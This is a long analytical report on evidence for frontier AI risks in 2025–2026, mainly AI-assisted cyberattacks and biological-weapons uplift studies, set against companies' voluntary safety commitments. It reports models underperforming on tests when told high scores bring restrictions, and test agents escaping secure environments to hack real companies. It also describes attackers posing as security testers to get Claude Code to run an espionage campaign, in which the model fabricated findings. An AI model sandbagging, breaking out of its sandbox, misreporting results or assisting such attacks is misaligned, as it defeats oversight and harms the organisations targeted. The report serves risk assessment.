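# Evidence for Current AI Risks and the Record of AI Companies' Voluntary Safety Commitments

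## What counts as evidence, and what the companies promised

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have promised governments that they will test those models for dangerous abilities, publish how they manage severe risks, and hold back any models they cannot make safe. These commitments are voluntary. Companies make them publicly, to or through a government, and breaking one carries no legal penalty in itself. Judging the commitments requires evidence of whether the models pose real dangers and a record of what the companies did after making them.

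A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write an essay, a computer program or a laboratory protocol. The model gains these abilities through training rather than hand-programming. During training, an algorithm processes huge amounts of data and adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the outputs improve. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. Many frontier models now also work as agents, taking actions through software tools with little human supervision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which limits the number of companies that can do it.

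Governments turned to promises before laws partly because promises can be made faster. The best models improve noticeably from month to month, as Bengio and colleagues point out, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Governments also knew less than developers, who know what data went into a model, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests, and who keep much of this private. A government that sees AI as a strategic industry may also hesitate to slow its own firms.

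Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in a measure that doesn't work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. A UN scientific panel repeated the warning in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Voluntary promises by companies looked like a way around this, but a company that delays a release for more testing can still lose customers to one that doesn't.

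The main promises came in three rounds:

- July 2023, White House: seven American companies promised the Biden administration, among other things, to test their models before release.
- May 2024, Seoul: at an international summit, 16 developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models.
- 29 September 2026, White House: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, give as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a title that uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the pact the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls.

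A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what level of capability triggers action, and what the company then does. That level is called a capability threshold, for instance the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. A model that crosses a threshold requires stronger safeguards, which are any measures that lower risk, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, and protecting its weights from theft. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies publish each model's test results, risks and safeguards in a system card, also called a model card. An external audit is a check of those claims by a body the company does not control.

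### Five kinds of evidence

A threshold is useful only if somebody can tell whether a model has crossed it, and a company that promises to manage a risk needs some idea of how large the risk is. The available evidence comes in five kinds, each suited to different questions, and much of the public argument about AI risk comes from mistaking one kind for another.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In a capability evaluation, testers score a model on a fixed set of tasks and often compare its score with that of human experts. The score measures ability, but it doesn't show that anyone has misused that ability, which may not carry over from the test to a real laboratory or company network. The score can be too high if the test questions leaked into the training data, or if a multiple-choice format lets the model guess from superficial cues. It can be too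 low if the testers fail to draw out what the model can do. Outside groups have reportedly added supporting software to some models and got more hacking ability out of them than tests before release had measured. In some experiments, models have also scored worse after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between a model's test results and its behaviour in use the "evaluation gap". In one of their examples, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as the unadjusted models.

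Uplift trials measure how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had, a difference called uplift. Researchers give one group access to the model and another group, say, only the internet, then compare how well they do the same task. The result is a closer measure of harm than a test score because it leaves out whatever people could have found with a search engine anyway. Weapons treaties and national security law limit what researchers can study, so participants usually do something harmless that resembles the dangerous task, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Trials are also slow and often small. The early ones on biological weapons mostly found little or no effect, but Bengio and colleagues note that they had few participants, who may not have been representative, and that newer models soon made the results out of date. The typical error is to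 treat a null result from a small trial of an old model as reassurance about a new one.

Projects such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect and sort incident reports, many of them from the press. This produces a set of cases and a count over time. One well-documented case proves that something can happen, which no test score can do. The count is much weaker evidence because it depends on who reports. People and institutions that lose money to AI-assisted fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment, so the count is probably too low. The OECD monitor's monthly count of incidents with AI-generated content has climbed since 2021, but growing press interest could raise such a count even if the harm stayed flat.

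Company reports of misuse draw on logs of what users asked a model to do, which no outsider has. A developer's security staff look for suspicious accounts, ban them and publish selected cases, sometimes with an estimate of how much of the work the model did. These reports are often the best available view of what attackers are trying, but they include only cases that the company detected and chose to publish. They miss attackers who run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on their own machines. The logs also can't show what an attacker would have managed without the model.

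Finally, population statistics come from surveys or official records that cover a whole population or a fair sample of it. They give a rate or a trend, and they are the only kind of evidence that can establish how common a harm is. But they often don't isolate the cause, and their averages can hide differences between groups. Research on jobs shows the second problem. Bengio and colleagues cite American and Danish research that found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and overall employment. That can be true alongside the results of several other studies they cite, in which employment had fallen since late 2022 among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations but had held steady or grown among older workers in the same jobs.

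### No evidence of harm, and evidence of no harm

"No evidence of harm" means that nobody has found any, perhaps because nobody looked hard. "Evidence of no harm" is stronger because it requires a search that found no harm but probably would have if there were any.

Suppose a model doubles the share of novices who complete a dangerous task, from 10% to 20%. An uplift trial with 50 people in each group would have only about a 30% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level, so researchers would find "no significant effect" about 70% of the time. To raise the chance of detection to 80%, they would need about 200 people per group.

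The same goes for attempts to break a safeguard. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, because a method that works once in a hundred tries has about a 5% chance of failing all 300 times. At that rate, an attacker with thousands of tries would almost certainly get through. In red-teaming, testers play the attacker. Bengio and colleagues write that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low", particularly where the testers had limited access or resources.

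In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That result does not establish that the models would give such help, so it would be a mistake to treat the releases as evidence of a demonstrated danger rather than of caution under uncertainty.

### How the International AI Safety Report weighs the risks

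The February 2026 report already cited is the broadest attempt to combine all five kinds of evidence. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, commissioned the series, and the first edition appeared in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. A writing team of more than 30 drafted this second edition, outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to senior academics, civil society groups, companies and an Expert Advisory Panel. Over 100 experts contributed. The panel's members were nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report does not name the United States, home to most of the companies at issue, among the nominating countries.

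The panel gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which is a reason for some care. Many of the cited works also come from for-profit AI companies or have mostly industry authors, and the bibliography marks these with an asterisk. For instance, the main finding of substantial uplift on biological weapons tasks rests on Anthropic's own publication.

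Bengio and colleagues limit themselves to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of capability, and leave aside matters such as bias, privacy and copyright that the first edition had covered. They sort the risks into malicious use, where people set out to do harm; malfunctions, where the system itself goes wrong; and systemic risks, which come from wide adoption across society. They single out harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as having robust empirical evidence. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence is modelling, laboratory work and theory. Risk by risk, their assessment in February came to this:

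| Risk | Well documented | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| *Malicious use* | | |
| Fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images | That these harms occur | How common and how severe they are |
| Influence and manipulation | That AI-written content changes beliefs in experiments | How much it does outside the laboratory |
| Cyberattacks | That criminals and state-linked groups use AI | Whether AI has raised the overall scale or severity of attacks |
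| Biological and chemical weapons | That models supply expert-level information | How far practical obstacles still stop people |
| *Malfunctions* | | |
| Unreliable output | That false information and faulty code cause harm | How agents fail, especially in groups |
| Loss of control | Early signs of the relevant abilities in laboratories | Likelihood, nature and timing |
| *Systemic risks* | | |
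| Jobs | Rapid but uneven adoption | The size of future effects on work and wages |
| Human autonomy | Some over-reliance on AI output | Long-term effects |

For most of the risks in the table, there is evidence that something happens or that a model has some ability, but it is uncertain how often it happens or how much of it AI caused. This is because there are many test scores, incidents and company reports but few good uplift trials or population statistics.

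### What has moved since February 2026

The report drew on evidence published before December 2025, and its entry on loss of control is now the most outdated. Bengio and colleagues wrote then that current systems lacked the capabilities for it, that the worrying behaviours had appeared mainly in laboratory experiments, and that nobody had reported AI systems carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

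The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the 40-member UN body that gave the July warning about late evidence, examined the Hugging Face breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that the three conditions researchers had warned about had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend.) The February report, which shared a leader with the panel, had listed nearly the same three conditions, so the panel was applying an existing theory to a new case rather than independently confirming it.

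The definition of "loss of control" also changed. In February it meant that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so the Hugging Face breach would not qualify, because people stopped it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the term for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The new wording explains only part of the apparent difference between the two documents, because an autonomous attack on a real company is new under either definition. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declines to treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. Two days later, Bengio went further and spoke of an "unprecedented threat" in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, which was a call to act rather than a review of evidence.

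Governments have begun to assess models themselves. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. In an earlier directive, the government had asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. Such assessments could in time produce evidence that doesn't depend on what companies choose to publish. So far outsiders have little way to judge them, because the White House decided not to release its framework for evaluating frontier models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

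## Evidence on cyberattacks

A cyberattack usually starts with a search for a way in, such as a software flaw (a vulnerability) or a leaked password. Once inside, the attacker moves to more valuable systems, then steals data or causes damage. AI can help at every stage. Models can find flaws in code, write small programs that use those flaws to break in, and sort through stolen files.

They can also work on many targets at once. Automatic scanners have probed networks in bulk for decades, but a skilled person had to interpret the results and decide what to do next. Security agencies use the term "agentic offensive framework" for software in which a model does much of that work. The operator sets a goal, and the software splits it into steps, runs ordinary security tools, reads the results and picks the next move. Many of these frameworks began as tools for penetration testing, in which security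 staff attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

### Campaigns tied to particular groups

The strongest evidence comes from campaigns in which investigators identified both the attackers and the AI system they used. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an early one. In mid-September 2025, the company found that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using its programming agent, Claude Code, for cyberattacks. The group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded.

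The attackers posed as employees of security firms running defensive tests and gave Claude small jobs that each looked legitimate. Claude did most of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person worked for two to ten minutes. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

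Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Security researchers questioned that figure soon after the report came out, with some reason. The report never defines the unit of work. It doesn't seem to be working time, because people account for only about 3 to 5% of the time in the two sequences with timings, not the 10 to 20% that the estimate implies. Anthropic also treats the speed of the requests, several per second, as proof of autonomy. The speed shows that a machine sent the requests, as it would with an ordinary scanner, but it is weak evidence of who made the decisions. The report includes none of the network addresses or file names that other companies would need to look for the same group. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders should use AI too.

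Anthropic admits in the report, against that interest, that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The evidence that the campaign happened is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how automated it was.

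By autumn 2026 the evidence no longer depended on one developer's logs. Microsoft and CrowdStrike, two companies that investigate attacks on their customers, each tied a China-based or China-aligned group to ARTEX, an open-source framework that appeared in July. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) gives figures for both:

- The group that Microsoft tracks used AI agents to try to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. It also reached customers' systems through ConnectWise, a supplier of IT software. In several cases the group had privileged access less than three hours after it first targeted an organisation.
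- The group that CrowdStrike tracks targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. It got far enough to plant malicious software at nine of them, or fewer than one in twenty.

Both firms sell protection against such attacks, but they identified the same tool in separate investigations. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the operations.

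### The rise in autumn 2026

Individual campaigns can't show whether AI-assisted attacks are becoming more common. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations deal with attacks, reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The agency attributed the rise largely to the wide availability of frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity.

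The NCSC is well placed to notice a change, but the published accounts give no count, so "marked" could mean a 50% rise or a tenfold one. Current frameworks are also easy to detect because they make a lot of noise on a network. The agency warns that later ones may be quieter. If so, reports could fall while attacks continue.

Figures are available for Japan, where companies must report a breach of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (Jiji Press, 2026) gives the monthly figures from July, and *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com staff, 2026) gives the total of 2,094 reports from April to 16 October. Subtracting the figures from July onward from that total leaves 514 reports for April to June, or about 170 a month.

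| Period in 2026 | Breach reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 514 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the spring rate, even though the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms. Better reporting alone is unlikely to explain a jump that large. But the Commission counts reports from companies, and one attack can produce many reports. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that data leaked from about 2,200 companies when attackers breached KARTE, an online service that many businesses use, on 13 November. A private survey described in the same article found only 237 breaches in Japan that month, so it must have counted the KARTE attack as one case or a few. The survey also found that breaches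 at business cloud providers rose from fewer than 10 a month until the summer to 52 in November. The number of victims in Japan has clearly grown, but the number of separate attacks may have grown much less.

No one measured how many of the Japanese breaches involved AI, either. Nippon.com reports only that many "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools.

The American warnings are firmer about AI's role but contain no totals. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns running worldwide since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. The FBI based its guidance on its own investigations and victims' reports, and included technical traces that defenders can check. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*,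 notes that the FBI did not identify the targeted agencies or the attackers.

Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators. The Hacker News points out that the agency didn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. The warnings show that such attacks are reaching important American organisations, but they can't be used to estimate how often the attacks succeed.

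### Faster and cheaper, but not new

The agencies that report the rise also say that the attackers are doing nothing new. The NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, that the agents ran tools a typical attacker already had, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that even the models that broke into real companies' systems during developers' tests in summer 2026 mostly used basic means, such as exposed passwords.

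This is good evidence that AI has not made existing defences useless, but much weaker evidence that it adds little harm. The NCSC says that, compared with people working without them, the frameworks work faster, search exhaustively, learn at once from failures and cost little to run at scale. An exposed key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. Many organisations stayed safe despite bad security because nobody had the time to attack them, and cheap agents remove that protection. The uplift here is in speed and cost, and no controlled trial has measured its size.

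"Not new" may also soon stop being true. On 1 December, a week after its post on familiar weaknesses, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built, in which the institute had planted no flaw for them to find. The two NCSC posts are consistent, because the earlier one describes what attackers did in the autumn, often with cheap open models, and the later one describes what the strongest models can do in tests. Companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for hacking ability with such test results in mind. If cheap models catch up, the November description will go out of date.

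### A constant share of a growing number

Counts of software flaws are the other main counter-evidence. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that researchers recorded more than 100,000 flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but it also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

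When the total number of flaws grows, a steady share means that attackers exploited more of them. In round numbers, if there were 50,000 flaws in 2025 and 100,000 in 2026, a 1.4% share means attackers exploited 700 in the first year and 1,400 in the second. The number of exploited flaws had already doubled with six weeks of 2026 left. If AI had only helped defenders find obscure flaws that no attacker would use, the number exploited would have stayed at 700 and the share would have fallen to 0.7%.

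That result seems to conflict with reports from Britain. As late as 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in flaws. The two may be measuring different things. An exploited flaw counts once no matter how many companies attackers use it against, so the number of exploited flaws can double without the number of attacks doubling. Attacks can also increase without raising the flaw count if they rely on stolen passwords or exposed keys. Much of the activity in autumn 2026 was of this kind, including the sign-in attempts that Microsoft described. VulnCheck's percentage therefore can't settle whether AI-assisted attacks are rising.

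### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but maintainers still have to confirm each flaw, then write and test a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install the new version. Large companies can speed up their part, though many other maintainers have far smaller staffs. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

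Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that AI has found. VulnCheck reviewed it and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). About 4% of these 5,083 flaws had a recorded fix, though the true share could be higher if the ledger lags behind the maintainers' work. Maintainers normally keep the details of a flaw private until a fix is ready, so attackers don't necessarily know about the unfixed ones, but an attacker with a similar AI model may find them too.

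The emergency over PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, shows how a leak about security flaws can disrupt websites. Researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to examine PHP's code and reported two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The fixes came out on 21 October, but word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would reach sites before they were patched. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

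By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. SC Media UK noted in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that nobody had reported mass exploitation. Defenders appear to have avoided the disaster they feared in those first days, though this meant restricting major websites. The episode shows that AI can find serious flaws in software that much of the web relies on, but not that AI helped anyone exploit them.

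### How much of this is due to AI

These figures differ in how firmly anyone has tied them to AI:

| Figure | Link to AI |
|---|---|
| About 30 targets in the 2025 espionage campaign | Attributed: Anthropic saw the group's requests to Claude |
| More than 2,250 cloud accounts and 200 organisations targeted in 2026 | Attributed: Microsoft and CrowdStrike identified the framework |
| "Marked rise" in Britain, "numerous" incidents in the US | Attributed, but without a number |
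| Recorded flaws more than doubled | Mostly attributed: VulnCheck credits AI with most of the surge |
| Exploited flaws roughly doubled | Coincides: the extra attacks may or may not have used AI |
| 830 breach reports in 16 days in Japan | Coincides: nobody has published the share that involved AI |

The largest increases in harm are in the last two rows, where the link to AI is weakest. AI is a plausible cause of both, given the timing and the documented campaigns. But the ninefold rise in Japan is not a measure of AI's effect, because the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

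### Whether attackers or defenders gain

NCSC officials have argued both sides. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, said that AI would favour attackers for now, because an attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, which suits automation, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. Defenders often can't tell whether an action worked, and a bad fix to a live system can cause the very outage they were trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each step. The Associated Press reported an example of such an outage two months later in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

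The NCSC said in its annual review in November that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", but that this advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment. Defenders own the systems, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. They can also run the same models on their own networks before an attacker does. Martin reports that a British government trial of this kind, planned for four weeks and later expanded, found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical.

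The two views are compatible if attackers gain first and defenders later. The evidence from 2026 fits an early gain for attackers, but it is a weaker test of whether defenders will gain later. Vulnerabilities have been found faster than they have been fixed, and criminals adopted ARTEX within weeks of its release. More than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that defenders had a "limited window" to prepare, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* (2026).

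A developer can lengthen that window by giving defenders its strongest models first, but it can only control the use of its own service. Anthropic could ban the accounts behind the 2025 campaign, but nobody can ban a group that runs an open model with its own copy of a framework. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. Researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after 8 October. Some of the panels belong to researchers and authorised testers.

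## Evidence on biological and chemical weapons

Cyberattacks are frequent enough to count, but biological and chemical attacks are rare, and nobody can run a trial with real weapons. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, which are written tests and "uplift" trials that measure how much AI helps people with harmless tasks.

Forecasting harm from a proxy requires several inferences. A model that answers hard biology questions must also be able to pass its knowledge on to someone who lacks it, and that person must be able to do the laboratory work. Someone who succeeds in a well-stocked laboratory would still have to obtain materials unnoticed, produce enough of an agent and use it. No ethical experiment can show how often laboratory skill would lead to an attack.

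### What the models know

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which has 322 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

The experts' low score partly reflects strict marking. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question lists four to ten statements and the answer must identify all the true ones. A virologist who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time would get a five-statement question right only 24% of the time, if the judgements are independent. With 85% accuracy per statement, the figure is 44%. A modest advantage on single statements could therefore account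 for the whole gap between o3 and the experts.

Newer models score higher still. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on an updated version of the test, according to Anthropic's September 2026 system card. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, assessed an unreleased model in April 2026 and found that it exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests. Two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol got the highest scores yet on three of four such tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

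Small differences in score between models mean little. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version of the virology test and lower on the new one. But there is solid evidence that the best models outscore most experts on written questions about laboratory biology.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps people in the laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant methods. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

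From June to August 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had no instructor, no written procedure and no list of the right materials. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together they imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed the three middle tasks. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

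| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

On the main outcome, the AI group did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). Several secondary results favoured AI. The AI group finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner and had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group than in the other group had completed the step.

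None of these secondary results is strong on its own. The difference in cell growing narrowly missed significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and reached it only among regular attenders (P = 0.025). These were one-sided tests, which are more lenient, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI probably gave some help, but it may have given none, and it probably didn't triple the success rate.

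### What the null result can rule out

Only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the true completion rate for this group was very probably below about 13%. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not enable most novices to complete this work in eight weeks.

The trial provides much weaker evidence on whether AI improved participants' chances. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need roughly 250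 people in each group, even with a one-sided test.

The researchers also made the work easier in some ways than it would be in a real plot, by supplying the laboratory and materials, splitting the work into separate tasks and simplifying some of it. But they made it harder by barring participants from studying at home or asking anyone for help, and by stopping after eight weeks. A real group could take longer and include someone with training.

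The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over the trial's design. Advance registration and blind judging make it unlikely that the Forum's involvement affected the result. The age of the models is a bigger problem, because GPT-5 became available partway through the trial and companies have since released several stronger generations.

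### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Zhang and colleagues found a large effect with models of the same generation, so newer models can't explain the disagreement. They gave novices eight sets of written and computer-based biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

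That interval begins just above the upper end of Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate. The two studies measured different outcomes, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A better explanation is tacit skill, which people learn by watching and practising. Participants have to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy, and correct written advice may not be enough for that. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

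The novices also had trouble getting good help from the models, a problem researchers call weak elicitation. In the laboratory, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In the written study, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

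The remaining reasons are statistical. A written test produces many scored answers from each person, so even a small study can detect a change. In the laboratory trial, only nine people completed the core tasks, so it could have missed a real effect. In the written study, just ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI, did most of the non-programming tasks, so its result is more reliable for those questions than for novices in general. SecureBio co-wrote that study, helped create the virology test and assesses new models before release, so much of the public evidence depends on one organisation's judgement of what to measure.

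### Uplift studies by the companies

Companies have published few trials of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found one, by Anthropic, among seven leading developers. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A trial of that size can detect only a very large effect, and this one measured planning rather than laboratory work.

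Anthropic ran two more uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared in April 2026. In one, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise worked on a catastrophic scenario. None produced a plan that graders considered both credible and much improved by the model, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the card.

In September, Anthropic had panels of experts rate Mythos 5.1's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. The panel judged plans that experts developed with the model largely feasible, and plans by Anthropic's own science fellows only marginally feasible. The model made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures, and people with relevant expertise were more likely to catch these mistakes. Consistent with the laboratory trial, the model helps most when the user already knows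 enough to correct it.

Anthropic also had five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, spend 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of the three generalists from those of the two plant-disease specialists. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model, but people are poor judges of what they would have managed otherwise. No team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how much it helped.

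*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar exercise from Anthropic's November card. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time saved is an estimate rather than a measurement, but the results suggest that the models speed up research without yet making the resulting plans workable.

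The evidence on chemical weapons is much thinner. In the September card, it consists mainly of three experts' ratings. Two rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a score of 0. Three ratings that differ this much can't support a firm conclusion either way.

### Designing proteins that bind

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported results from physical experiments. Proteins do much of their work by binding (sticking) to other molecules, and many drugs work the same way. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised biology models then filled in the sequences and helped choose which designs to test.

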